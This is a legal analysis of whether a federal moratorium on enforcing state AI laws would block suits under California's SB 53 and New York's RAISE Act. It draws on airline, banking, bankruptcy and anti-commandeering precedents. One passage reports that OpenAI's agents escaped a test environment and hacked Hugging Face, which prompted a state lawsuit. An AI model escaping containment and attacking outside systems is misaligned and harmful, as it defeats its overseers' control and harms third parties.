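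The main disagreement was over general laws that also apply to AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said states could still use consumer protection laws that did not target AI specifically. A supporter writing for AEI, a conservative think tank, likewise expected privacy, consumer and fraud laws to remain usable. In their memo, opponents replied that the allowance for general laws was empty because it depended on comparable non-AI systems that mostly do not exist. Branch went further in *Stop AI Preemption*, a Public Citizen briefing, describing the ban as blocking "any civil law" governing AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not count as general laws in any case, since they apply only to companies that develop frontier AI models.

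## What counts as enforcement, and what could state officials still do?

An enforcement ban worded like the House moratorium would stop new penalty suits. It would probably also stop an attorney general from continuing a suit already in court, threatening a new one, or using a general business statute to punish a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. State agencies could probably still receive incident reports and publish what they learned, and the attorney general could probably still sue an AI company for ordinary deception. Subpoenas and employees' suits are harder to classify.

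To decide what "enforce" means, a court would look at how the Supreme Court has read similar federal statutes. The closest cases are two about airlines and one about banks.

### The airline cases

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended most federal control of airfares. To keep states from imposing their own controls, Congress provided that no state may "enact or enforce any law" relating to an airline's "rates, routes, or services".

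In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines, Inc.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court applied those words to state attorneys general. In 1987 their national association adopted guidelines on airline advertising, which it said explained existing consumer laws. In February 1988 seven attorneys general sent the major airlines a memorandum warning that leaving surcharges out of advertised fares broke those laws. In November Texas sent several airlines formal notices that it intended to sue. The airlines sued first, in federal court, and obtained an order against the state.

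The Supreme Court voted five to three to uphold the order as far as it concerned fare advertising. It held that the act preempts any state enforcement action with "a connection with, or reference to" airline rates, routes or services. Texas had argued that the ban did not cover consumer laws that apply to every business, but Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the opinion, called this exception an "utterly irrational loophole".

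In the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Airlines, Inc. v. Wolens* (1995), the plaintiffs were private customers. Members of American's frequent-flyer program sued in Illinois because the airline had devalued miles they had already earned. They relied on the state's consumer fraud statute and on their contracts with the airline. The Court rejected the fraud claim because the statute imposed the state's own standards on airline marketing, but it allowed the contract claim because that claim only held American to its "own, self-imposed undertakings".

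These cases would help a developer argue for a broad meaning of "enforce", since one involved suits that Texas had only threatened and the other private plaintiffs. But the airline clause bars states from enacting laws as well as enforcing them, while the House moratorium barred only enforcement. The airline clause also covers any law "relating to" rates, routes or services, while the moratorium covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI.

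Scalia treated that second difference as important. He wrote in *Morales* that Congress would have used the word "regulate" if it had wanted a narrow clause, and he quoted an earlier case for the view that a law regulates a subject only if it is specifically directed at that subject. The opinion therefore supports the states' position on which laws the moratorium would cover. He also pointed out that the federal Department of Transportation could still punish deceptive airline advertising. The moratorium gave no federal agency a comparable role, which might make a judge more reluctant to read it broadly.

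California might cite *Wolens* to defend a penalty suit against a company that violated its frontier AI framework, because the company writes the framework itself. The argument is weak because SB 53 requires the company to write and follow the framework, and the penalty goes to the state, whereas the customers in *Wolens* were enforcing a bargain they had made with American Airlines. A customer whose contract with an AI company incorporated the framework would have a stronger argument under *Wolens*.

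### The bank case

In 2005 Eliot Spitzer, then New York's attorney general, sent several national banks letters "in lieu of subpoena" requesting private lending data to see whether they had broken the state's fair-lending laws. The National Bank Act limits who may exercise "visitorial powers" (a government's powers to inspect and supervise a corporation) over national banks. The federal bank regulator had interpreted the term to include "prosecuting enforcement actions", so it and a banking trade group sued to stop him.

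The U.S. Supreme Court decided the dispute in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), named after Spitzer's successor. It held, five to four, that the attorney general could sue the banks under state law but could not subpoena them on his own authority. Scalia, again writing for the majority, reasoned that an attorney general who sues is enforcing the law, while one who demands a bank's records without going to court is supervising the bank.

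The House moratorium would have done roughly the opposite, forbidding the lawsuits without mentioning supervision. A state could therefore cite *Cuomo* to argue that it may still inspect a developer's records, because supervision and enforcement are different powers. That argument would go somewhat beyond the case, since the Court was interpreting "visitorial powers", a term with centuries of legal history, rather than the ordinary word "enforce".

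Scalia also criticised the regulator's view because it left state lending laws valid but stopped the state from enforcing them: "The bark remains, but the bite does not." A state might quote this against an enforcement ban, but Scalia was interpreting an ambiguous statute and thought the result of the regulator's reading was "bizarre." He did not hold that Congress lacks the power to produce such a result, and the House text did so expressly.

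### Which official acts would the ban cover?

The table starts with the clearest case of enforcement and ends with the acts least likely to count.

| State action | Would the ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| Filing a penalty suit | Yes |
| Imposing New York's $1,000 daily penalty | Yes |
| Continuing a penalty suit filed before the ban | Probably |
| Sending a letter that threatens a suit during the ban | Probably |
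| Issuing a subpoena about a breach of SB 53 or the RAISE Act | Probably, but open to argument |
| Holding a company to a settlement | Depends on the terms |
| Collecting a final judgment | Probably not |
| Receiving and reviewing incident reports | Almost certainly not |
| Publishing aggregate reports | Almost certainly not |

New York's daily penalty counts as enforcement even though an agency imposes it, because the state would still be punishing a company for breaking the RAISE Act.

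**Pending suits.** The House text limited what a state could do during the ten years, including in suits filed earlier. An attorney general who took an old case to trial in that period would therefore be enforcing the law during the ban. The state could argue that courts hesitate to apply a new statute to pending cases unless Congress clearly tells them to. But the ban would control the state's next steps in the lawsuit without changing the legal effect of the company's earlier conduct. A judge might pause the case instead of dismissing it, which would preserve the original filing date if the state could resume later.

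**Judgments.** Suppose a court orders a company to pay a $1 million penalty and the last appeal ends a month before the ban begins. The company now owes the state a debt, which the state can collect under the same procedures as any other creditor. Scalia used a similar example in *Cuomo*. He wrote that a state collecting on a court judgment against a bank is not exercising supervisory power, even if a supervisor could have compelled the same payment. His test was "what sovereign power has been invoked", and under it the state would be relying on the court's judgment, not on SB 53. The company could answer that collecting the penalty is the last step in enforcing SB 53, and that lawyers ordinarily speak of "enforcing" a judgment. The state has the somewhat better argument, but only if the judgment is final, because a state that collects while an appeal is pending is still continuing its suit.

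**Settlements.** A company that settles before the ban might agree to pay money, change its conduct, or both. Unpaid money is much like a judgment debt. Promises about future conduct are more difficult. If the company promised to have outsiders test each new model, the state could cite *Wolens* and argue that it is enforcing a bargain. If the company promised only to "comply with SB 53", a court would have to apply SB 53 to decide whether it had kept the promise, and the ban would probably stop the state from suing. Even the more specific promise might not be enforceable, because the plaintiffs in *Wolens* were airline customers, and a developer could argue that it settled only because the state threatened to enforce SB 53. If a judge had made the settlement a court order, the company could also ask the judge to lift the order because the law had changed.

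**Subpoenas.** New York Executive Law section 63(12) lets the attorney general issue subpoenas when investigating "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in business. Compelling a company to hand over evidence for a penalty suit is part of enforcing the law in the ordinary sense, and the suit would be unlawful during a ban. New York could argue from *Cuomo* that such a subpoena is supervision rather than enforcement. It would have a stronger case if it were investigating fraud under a general statute it could still enforce, or if it needed to preserve evidence for a suit it could lawfully bring after the ban. It could also ask the company to keep its records, without any threat.

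**Warning letters.** Under the ban, an attorney general probably could not write, "Publish a framework within 30 days or we will sue." In the bank case, the Court agreed that if a threatened action is unlawful, a judge may also forbid a request backed by that threat. *Morales* is less direct, because the order there stopped Texas from carrying out its threats and the Court did not decide whether the letters were themselves enforcement. A letter that only told a company it was breaking SB 53 would be harder to block, because nothing would happen if the company ignored it. Calling a letter advisory would not settle the matter, since the 1988 memorandum to the airlines described itself as advisory but also mentioned "immediate enforcement actions".

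Receiving an incident report does not compel anyone to do anything, so under a federal enforcement ban, California's Office of Emergency Services could still keep its reporting system open, review reports and pass them to other agencies. New York's office could do the same, and could also accept disclosure statements and developers' payments toward its running costs. It could not penalize a developer that refused to file or pay.

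Both states could also publish what they learned. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report of aggregated, anonymized information on incidents, starting in January 2027. The attorney general must produce a similar report on disclosures by AI companies' employees. New York's annual reports begin in 2028. The text published by the New York State Senate allows the office that writes them to include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. These duties fall on state officials, so performing them would not enforce anything against a company. A developer might object if New York named it in a report for failing to file, but the bad publicity would not be a legal penalty.

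### Suing under a general statute

An attorney general who could not bring a penalty action might try to sue under a broader law. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a breach of almost any other law can count as an "unlawful" practice. The attorney general could claim that a developer violated the Unfair Competition Law by failing to publish the framework that SB 53 requires. New York's section 63(12) similarly allows suits over repeated illegal acts, although its main remedies are court orders and compensation, not civil penalties.

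An enforcement ban would probably block this kind of suit, even though the state would say it was enforcing a general statute that doesn't regulate AI. The court could not find an unlawful practice without first deciding that the company had breached SB 53, and it would then impose a penalty for that breach. In one respect, the company's position would be stronger than the airlines' was in *Morales*, because the duty itself would come from a statute about AI. The laws that Texas wanted to enforce in *Morales* applied to all businesses, and only the guidelines were specific to airlines.

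A suit over ordinary deception need not mention SB 53. If a developer falsely tells customers that outside experts tested a model, the attorney general can rely on the general rule against misleading the public. *Wolens* shows that a federal ban can block even such a claim, but the ban's broad words "relating to" were central to that result. Under the House moratorium, the state could argue that a general fraud law does not regulate AI, and also that it falls within the exception for general requirements.

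In *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation* (2025), the law firm McDermott Will & Emery found the moratorium's effect on such laws unclear, but it expected attorneys general to keep using them and thought courts were more likely to read the ban narrowly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already issued advisories in January 2025 saying that existing laws applied to AI.

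Bonta brought a suit of this kind in November 2026, when he sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls OpenAI a public nuisance, calls its safety promises deceptive, and wants it to give up profits from practices he describes as risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* confirms that the suit also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

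The deception claims would have a good chance of surviving a ban like the House moratorium. If the state also claimed that OpenAI violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework, the ban would probably block that claim but not the others. A penalty for deceiving the public would be easier to defend than the changes Bonta wants OpenAI to make. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI could argue that a court order containing such requirements regulates AI, even if the statute behind it does not.

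A published framework could also help the state prove deception. If a developer's framework promises outside testing and the developer skips it, the attorney general could treat the promise as a false public statement, as if it had appeared in an advertisement. The developer would have published the framework because of SB 53, but the state would not need to prove a violation of that law. This approach would not work against a company that published no framework or whose framework made no clear promise.

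Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might find that many if it counted each misleading statement or each affected customer separately. New York's attorney general might also be able to seek penalties under the FAIR Business Practices Act, a recent consumer law that allows enhanced civil penalties and restitution, according to the National Law Review.

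### Could employees still sue?

SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code that protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees.

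The ban's wording, "no State … may enforce," does not obviously cover an employee's suit, because the employee brings it and decides whether to continue. But a state court would usually hear the case, and if the employee won, a state judge would order the company to obey state law. A developer could argue that this order is enforcement by the state.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor concluded in her partial dissent in *Wolens* that the airline clause must stop anyone from enforcing the laws it covers. If a state "enforces" its law only when a state employee orders someone to do something, she wrote, a private claim might be forbidden in state court but allowed in federal court, where the judge is not a state employee. She thought this made little sense. The majority did not adopt her reasoning, but it rejected the private customers' claims under the consumer fraud statute.

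That is the developer's best argument, but the employee has two good answers. First, the airline clause also forbids states to "enact" certain laws, which makes it natural to stop private parties from using them, and the House moratorium did not contain that word. Second, if Congress had wanted to block private suits too, it could have written that "no person" may enforce the laws.

The employee could also argue that a rule against retaliation regulates how companies treat their staff, not AI models. The developer would point out that the chapter applies only to frontier developers and concerns only dangers from AI. An employee's suit would probably survive the House wording, though this is much less certain than for an ordinary fraud suit. A state labor agency would have a harder time penalizing the developer for retaliation, because the state would clearly be acting.

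Employees could also rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 expressly leaves in place. It protects people who report violations of law in any industry, so it does not regulate AI in particular. It also covers employees whose jobs don't involve safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act has no retaliation provision, so employees there would have to rely on the state's general labor law anyway.

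### How a developer would raise the ban

A developer could wait for the attorney general to sue and then ask the court to dismiss the case because federal law forbids it. American Airlines raised the airline clause this way in *Wolens*, which went through the Illinois courts before the U.S. Supreme Court decided it. An AI developer would probably have to make its argument in state court first too, because a defendant usually cannot move a case to federal court merely because its defense rests on federal law.

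The developer could instead sue first and ask a federal court for an injunction. States are generally immune from such suits, but under *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision, a company can sue the official who is about to enforce an invalid law. The airlines sued this way in Texas, and *Morales* sets out what a company must show.

A developer could get an injunction only if the threat of enforcement were imminent. A formal notice of intent to sue would normally be enough, but the possibility that the attorney general might one day use SB 53 would not. The developer must also show that defending itself later would not be an adequate remedy. In the airline case, Texas law imposed further penalties for repeated violations, so an airline that broke the law while waiting for a ruling risked very large penalties. Penalties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act also add up with each violation,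 so developers could make the same argument.

The injunction would cover only what the attorney general had threatened. In the airline case, the trial judge barred any state action affecting rates, routes or services, and the Supreme Court narrowed the order to fare advertising. If California threatened to sue a developer over a missing framework, the developer could not use that threat to get an order that also blocked suits over misleading statements and incident reports.

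Federal courts often refuse to interfere with a state case that has already begun and involves important state interests, so a developer that received a warning letter would have good reason to go to federal court before the attorney general filed a penalty action. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that rule applied to the airlines, because Texas had not raised it. The developer might not have to sue alone, since the federal regulator and a trade group brought the challenge in *Cuomo*.

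None of this would help a developer much against a suit by an employee, because an employee is not a state official about to enforce the law. The developer would have to raise the ban as a defense in that suit. Under SB 53, an injunction protecting an employee stays in effect during an appeal, so a developer might have to obey one while a higher court decided whether the federal ban covered the case.

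## Would the laws remain valid while they could not be enforced?

Under a ban worded like the House moratorium, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably remain valid, and a developer that ignored them would still be violating them. The House text forbade only enforcement, and courts have long accepted that a state law can remain valid while nobody may enforce it. The anti-commandeering rule makes the question harder, because a court might uphold the ban only by reading it as giving AI developers a right. The broader that right is, the harder it is to say that developers still have a duty under state law.

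Whether the law is dormant or federal law has displaced the duty would matter during the ban, as well as for any penalties after it. SB 53 protects safety employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act. If a developer skips outside testing that its framework promised, an employee might tell the attorney general. She has reported a violation if the law is dormant, but if federal law has displaced the duty, the developer can respond that there was no violation to report. She must then argue that her mistake about the law was reasonable or that she was also reporting a catastrophic danger.

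### The case for a dormant law

The argument that the duty survives has four premises:

1. The moratorium forbids states only to "enforce" their AI laws. Congress wrote "enact or enforce" in the Airline Deregulation Act, so it knows how to forbid more.
2. Federal law displaces a state duty only if Congress has chosen to displace it or the duty conflicts with federal law.
3. A developer can publish a framework and report incidents without violating the moratorium, so those duties do not conflict with it. Only a suit by the state does.
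4. A law can go on imposing a duty while no official may enforce it.

A developer would probably attack the third premise. A state rule can also conflict with federal law by obstructing what Congress was trying to achieve, and the moratorium's supporters wanted to spare developers the cost of complying with many different state laws. If developers must still comply, the ban saves them little. Hung similarly describes the provision as barring all state AI laws, including future ones, whether or not they conflicted with a federal rule, but this, like other broad descriptions of the ban, goes further than the text. The state would answer that Congress chose a particular means, and that a court should not widen the ban just because a wider one would have served Congress's purpose better.

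The fourth premise finds most of its support in a line of cases about bankruptcy.

### What happened to state insolvency laws

The Constitution lets Congress pass uniform bankruptcy laws, but for much of the nineteenth century no federal bankruptcy law was in force. States had their own insolvency laws for people who could not pay their debts. When a federal act began or ended, courts had to decide how this affected the state laws.

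Chief Justice John Marshall gave the basic answer in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sturges v. Crowninshield* (1819), when he wrote that a federal bankruptcy act could only suspend the states' power over the subject and that repealing the act "removes a disability to its exercise". He was rejecting an argument, made against a New York insolvency law, that Congress had permanently ended that power by once passing a bankruptcy act. However, he was discussing the states' power to pass laws, not the status of a particular statute while a federal act is in force.

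Later courts extended his reasoning to the statutes themselves. The case closest to SB 53 is the California Supreme Court's *Boedefeld v. Reed*, from 1880. Congress had repealed its bankruptcy act as of 1 September 1878, and the defendants then used California's insolvency law to clear their debts. A creditor objected that the state law could not cancel debts from the years when the federal act had suspended it. The court ruled for the debtors because suspension had meant that nobody could start a proceeding under the state law, "this, and nothing more". Similarly, an enforcement ban would stop the attorney general from starting a penalty action but leave the statute in place.

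*Tua v. Carriere*, an 1886 U.S. Supreme Court case, suggests that California and New York could have passed their laws even if the House ban had already been in force. A creditor had seized the goods of an insolvent New Orleans firm after its surviving partners surrendered its assets under Louisiana's insolvency law. He argued that the Louisiana law was void because the state had passed it while the federal bankruptcy act was in force. The Court found that Louisiana had had such a law since 1817 and had merely re-enacted it in 1870. It added that even a new law would have been valid, though inoperative until the federal act was repealed. The Court did not need this point to decide the case, and the creditor had already conceded that an older state law would revive after the repeal.

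Still, these cases give states only limited support. An insolvency law mainly offers debtors a procedure, so it leaves little for anyone to obey or disobey while that procedure is unavailable. The Court in *Tua* also compared a state law passed during the federal act to one that takes effect only when the federal act ends. In that position, SB 53 would be valid but impose no duties until July 2035. California could reply that the federal bankruptcy act set up a rival procedure, which the state procedure would have disrupted. The moratorium set up no federal program that a published framework could disrupt, so there would be less reason to suspend the duty to publish one.

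An older Massachusetts decision, *Atkins v. Spear*, is more helpful to the states. According to *Lothrop v. Highland Foundry Co*, a later Massachusetts case, a debtor had made certain payments and transfers while federal law suspended the state's insolvency law. After the state law revived, his opponents argued that those transactions invalidated his discharge from debt. The judge wrote that the law's restrictions had revived with it, "although the acts occurred during its suspension". A Maine decision, *In re Damon*, quotes this passage. California could cite it as evidence that a suspended law can set standards for conduct during its suspension. A developer would point out that the restrictions limited a benefit the debtor was seeking, whereas SB 53 would penalize a company that had not asked the state for anything.

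In *Sturges*, Marshall also distinguished an obligation from the remedy for breaking it. A state could stop jailing debtors, he wrote, and "leave the contract in full force". By analogy, a developer's duty to publish a framework could survive even if the state could no longer seek a penalty. But a debtor who no longer faced jail might still lose his property, while SB 53 gives the state no second remedy for an unpublished framework. The analogy therefore works only if a duty can exist without any sanction. SB 53 suggests that it can, because it already imposes some duties without penalties, including those on frontier developers below the revenue threshold.

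### Why courts do not delete statutes

Mitchell (2018) argues in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* that a statute remains law after a court holds it unconstitutional, until the legislature repeals it. Lawyers often say the court has "struck down" the statute, but the court can only decline to apply it and order officials not to enforce it. If a higher court later lifts the order, officials can enforce the statute again.

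Mitchell's comparison with presidents is even closer to an enforcement ban. In 1996 President Clinton told the Justice Department not to enforce a provision that restricted abortion-related information on the internet, because he considered it unconstitutional. In Mitchell's view, an instruction like that changes what officials may do but leaves the law in force. People who break the law risk a later president reversing the policy.

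Courts do not always behave as Mitchell thinks they should. In 1883 the Supreme Court refused to apply the Civil Rights Act of 1875 to racial discrimination by private innkeepers, theater owners and a railroad. Congress never repealed the provisions, yet later courts treated them as void even in cases about ships at sea, where Congress clearly had power to legislate. *What Is The Effect Of The "Judgment" From Harper I?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, accuses Chief Justice John Roberts of the same mistake in *Moore v. Harper*, a recent elections case. A state that relied on Mitchell's theory would therefore need the current Court to accept a contested view, which it may not do.

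Mitchell's argument also depends on the fact that judges cannot cancel a duty that a legislature has imposed. But the Supremacy Clause lets Congress override state duties on subjects within its powers. His article therefore supports the fourth premise, that a law can exist without enforcement, but it does not help decide whether Congress has removed the duty itself.

### The case for a displaced duty

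The argument on the other side comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). A federal statute barred states from authorizing sports gambling. New Jersey lifted its own ban at casinos and racetracks, and sports organizations sued, defending the federal statute as ordinary preemption. The Court held that the statute was an unconstitutional order to state legislatures, and explained what makes preemption valid.

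Applied to the moratorium, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The Constitution lets Congress regulate private parties but not state governments as such.
2. A preemption provision is therefore valid only if the best reading is that it regulates private parties, either by restricting them or by giving them rights.
3. The airline clause meets this test. The Court read it as giving airlines "a federal right to engage in certain conduct subject only to certain (federal) constraints".
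4. The moratorium is also addressed to states, so it is valid only if it gives AI developers a similar right to build and sell their models free of state AI rules.
5. If a developer has a federal right to operate without publishing a framework, California cannot also impose a duty to publish one.

On this view, Congress gave developers a right and merely phrased it as a ban on enforcement. The Court warned in *Murphy* against reading too much into how Congress phrases such provisions, which weakens the argument from the word "enforce". It also described a federal immigration statute as giving noncitizens a right to be free of registration requirements beyond the federal ones. A developer could claim an equivalent right to be free of state documentation requirements.

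The fourth premise is the weakest. The Court looked past the airline clause's grammatical subject, "no State", to ask whom the clause protected. But it did not decide that the verbs were irrelevant, and that clause barred states from enacting laws as well as enforcing them. If Congress forbids only enforcement, it may give developers a narrower right.

### The anti-commandeering problem

A state that wanted to sue during the ban could use the first two premises to attack it. It could argue that if the ban only restricts state officials, it regulates no private party, so Congress had no power to pass it and the attorney general could bring the penalty action at once.

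Defenders of the moratorium could have difficulty confining *Murphy* to orders that control what state legislatures may pass, even though the moratorium left legislatures alone and restricted officials such as the attorney general. The Court described the power Congress lacks more broadly, as a power to give direct orders to "the governments of the States", and an earlier case had protected local police officers from a federal command to run background checks on gun buyers. It would not help defenders much to argue that the police were ordered to act while the attorney general need only do nothing, because the Court called the same distinction "empty" when the sports organizations raised it about legislatures.

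The Court's reasons for the rule apply unevenly to the moratorium. One reason is that voters should know whom to blame. If a developer abandoned its safety framework and California did nothing, residents might blame the attorney general, even though Congress had barred the state from suing. An intact state statute would make that mistake easier. Another reason is that Congress should not shift the cost of its programs to the states. That concern is weak here because a state saves money when it cannot sue.

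Opponents have used *Murphy* against other federal statutes worded as prohibitions on states. A brief in *United States of America v. State of California et al* argued that the decision invalidates 8 U.S.C. 1373(a), which bars states from stopping their officials from sharing immigration information with federal authorities. The moratorium would be easier to defend than section 1373(a) because it protected an identifiable group of private companies from penalties.

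### A right not to face state enforcement

A court could also read the moratorium as giving developers a right not to face state enforcement for ten years. This would be more than an order to officials but less than a right to ignore state AI rules. Developers could raise it as a defense even if their duties under state law remained in force.

Federal law already blocks the enforcement of some obligations without canceling them. When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay stops most creditors from suing it or collecting from it. The company still owes the money during the stay, though some of the debts may be canceled later.

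A state challenging the ban would reply that this right is too limited to satisfy *Murphy*. The Court described the airlines as having a right "to engage in certain conduct", and the sports-gambling statute failed partly because it gave nobody a federal right to run a gambling business. If SB 53 still requires a developer to have a framework, the developer has no federal right to operate without one, and its position may be much like that of a would-be gambling operator. The state would add that the airlines remained subject to federal constraints, while the moratorium created no federal rules.

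Neither point seems decisive. The gamblers gained nothing from the federal statute, which was meant to keep their business illegal, but the moratorium would have protected developers from multimillion-dollar claims. The Court wrote that preemption can work through a federal law that "imposes restrictions or confers rights", so a law that only confers a right should be enough. The Court also required preemption to rest on one of Congress's powers, and the House had limited its text to AI models and systems that had entered interstate commerce, which Congress may regulate.

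The three readings lead to different results while the ban is running:

| How a court reads the ban | Is the ban valid? | Does the state-law duty survive? | Can the attorney general sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to state officials | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| A right not to face state enforcement | Probably | Yes | No |
| A right to be free of state AI rules | Very likely | No | No |

A developer loses the ban's protection if the ban is only an order to state officials, so it has reason to claim the broadest right. A state would first argue that the ban is such an order and therefore invalid. If that argument fails, the state will want the court to read the developer's right narrowly, so that the developer's duty under state law survives. The state can make both arguments in the alternative, but the first requires it to say that a right against enforcement does not really regulate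 private parties, while the second depends on such a right.

The middle reading fits the text best. Courts also prefer an interpretation that keeps a federal statute constitutional, and this one does so without adding a ban on state duties that the House did not write. However, no court has ruled on a clause that forbids only the enforcement of state AI laws, and a judge who thinks a valid preemption clause must free private conduct from state rules could reasonably choose the broader right.

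### SB 53's own clause on federal law

SB 53 has a clause that could remove the duty even if the federal ban does not. Section 5(e), in the text that AGORA reproduces, provides that the act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This could do more than the Supremacy Clause, which already gives priority to federal law, because section 5(e) is part of a California statute and California's courts have the final word on what it means. A developer could argue that Congress took away only enforcement but the California legislature chose to withdraw the duty itself.

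The clause matters only if the ban is valid. If a court rejected the ban as an order to state officials, there would be no preemption and SB 53 would apply in full. If a court upheld it, the next question would be how much of SB 53 it preempts. The possible answers can be tested on the duty to publish a framework and on CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the same act directs a state consortium to plan:

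| What a court treats as preempted | Duty to publish a framework | Penalty for not publishing | CalCompute planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement by the state | Applies | Does not apply | Applies |
| Each duty that the state may not enforce | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| The whole act | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

A court can safely reject the last answer. The words "to the extent" imply that part of the act may apply when another part does not, and section 5(a) separately preserves any provision that can take effect without an invalid one. It would also be strange for a ban on AI regulation to halt planning for a public computing cluster.

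The choice between the other two is closer. The developer's best evidence is the neighboring clause, section 5(d), under which the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a federal contract. If a contract with a federal agency forbids a company to disclose certain information, section 5(d) removes the duty to disclose it. Removing only the penalty and keeping the duty would make little sense. The developer would argue that "to the extent" in section 5(e) should also work duty by duty.

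California could answer that section 5(d) removes duties because a contract conflicts with what a company must do, while section 5(e) removes only the penalty action because an enforcement ban concerns what the state may do about a violation. Section 5(b) supports this reading because it requires courts to interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes, which include making safety practices public. Other parts of the act also impose duties without penalties, so the legislature evidently saw a use for duties even when the attorney general could not seek money for a breach.

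California's answer seems better if the federal right is only a right against enforcement. If it is a right to be free of state AI rules, section 5(e) cannot preserve the duty, because federal law has already displaced it and the clause only confirms that result.

The words "to the extent" would also limit the clause by company and by date. The Arkansas decision *Roberts Cotton Oil Company v. F. E. Morse & Company* (1911) applied the same idea to bankruptcy, holding that the federal act suspended conflicting state laws only for the persons and cases it covered. If a court decided that a model used only inside a company had never entered interstate commerce, SB 53 would apply to that model in full, including its penalties. Section 5(e) refers to an act that "is preempted", so it would have no effect once the ban expired, and California would not have to pass SB 53 again.

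### Would the result be the same in New York?

The federal analysis would be the same in New York. A court there would have to decide whether the moratorium was an order to officials, created a right against enforcement or created a right to be free of state AI rules, and each answer would affect the RAISE Act as it affects SB 53. The state-law analysis depends on whether the amended RAISE Act contains a clause like section 5(e). Anyone relying on the argument would need to check the full article for one.

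If the RAISE Act has no such clause, a developer in New York could not argue that the legislature had withdrawn duties that Congress left alone. It would have to show that federal law itself displaced them. Federal law could still preempt the act, because the Supremacy Clause applies whether or not a state statute mentions it. A court would set aside only the parts that conflicted with the federal ban.

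The two states could reach different results under the same federal wording. Suppose the courts agree that the moratorium gives developers only a right against enforcement, but California's courts read section 5(e) as removing every duty the state cannot enforce. A large developer that published no framework would then violate New York's law but not California's, although neither attorney general could sue it while the ban lasted.

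## Could an attorney general sue after the ban for violations committed during it?

An attorney general could probably sue after the ban for violations committed during it, as long as companies still had duties under state law at the time. The House text limited when a state could enforce its AI laws but did not permanently release companies from liability. If it had become law in July 2025, an attorney general could have waited until July 2035 and then sued over something a developer did in 2028. The suit might still fail because the deadline for filing it had passed. This is a serious risk in California, where the attorney general would probably have only one year to sue. A court might also hesitate to penalize a company for conduct that no state could act against when it happened.

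### What does the ten-year period limit?

The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), by an advocacy group that opposed the measure, prints the full House text. Under that text, no state "may enforce, during the 10-year period" that begins on enactment, any law of the kind it describes. The words about time directly follow "enforce", so they limit when a state may enforce a law rather than which conduct it may enforce the law against. Congress could have barred enforcement "with respect to conduct occurring during" the ten years, or provided that nobody would ever be liable for such conduct. The House text does neither, and it has no clause on past violations or limitation periods.

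A developer could reply that people don't always use "enforce" so literally. Suppose a city announces that its police will not enforce parking rules during a weekend festival. A driver who parked on the pavement on Saturday would be surprised to get a ticket for it on Monday, because most people would take the announcement to cover whatever drivers did that weekend. This reading also fits the moratorium's purpose of sparing developers a patchwork of state rules. If a breach in 2028 could still bring a $1 million penalty in 2035, a cautious developer would have to follow SB 53 throughout the moratorium.

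This argument has some force, but in the parking example, the city that made the promise is also the one that would issue the ticket. California would have promised developers nothing, and Congress would only have temporarily stopped it from enforcing its law. A delay would also help developers even without forgiving violations, since it would give Congress ten years to write a federal AI law, which could cancel the old claims. The literal reading therefore doesn't make the ban pointless, and a court would probably adopt it.

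The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has read a different temporary bar the same way. Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from implementing their medical marijuana laws. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), people facing federal marijuana charges argued that this clause blocked their prosecutions. The court agreed for anyone who had strictly complied with state law, but it called the problem "temporal" because the government had lost only the funds to continue. It warned in a footnote that the clause gave no immunity, and that if Congress restored the money, the government "could then prosecute individuals who committed offenses while the government lacked funding." It repeated the warning in *United States v. Alan Nixon*, where it rejected a defendant's broader reading of the clause.

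*McIntosh* is a useful but limited precedent for the states. Congress was restricting federal spending on federal prosecutions, so the case did not involve preemption. Marijuana clearly remained illegal under federal law, whereas a developer would dispute that SB 53 still imposed duties during a ban. Congress also had to renew the marijuana clause in each year's spending law, so a defendant had less reason to rely on it than a developer would have to rely on a ten-year statute.

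### How long would each state have to sue?

Neither penalty section sets its own limitation period, so the states' general rules apply.

Two California time limits could apply to a suit under SB 53. Section 338(a) of the Code of Civil Procedure, reprinted in the California Legislature's *AB287*, allows three years to sue on a liability created by statute, except for "a penalty or forfeiture". The California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure section 340* allows one year to sue on a statute for a penalty "to the people of this state". The one-year limit almost certainly governs, because SB 53 calls its sanction a civil penalty and only the attorney general can recover it.

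One year is short even without a federal ban, because the attorney general may not learn for months that a developer failed to file an incident report. The one-year rule does not expressly extend the deadline for late discovery, although courts sometimes delay the start of a limitation period when a defendant has hidden what it did.

After the ban ended, the attorney general could also sue over the breach under the Unfair Competition Law, which has a four-year limitation period but a much smaller penalty per violation.

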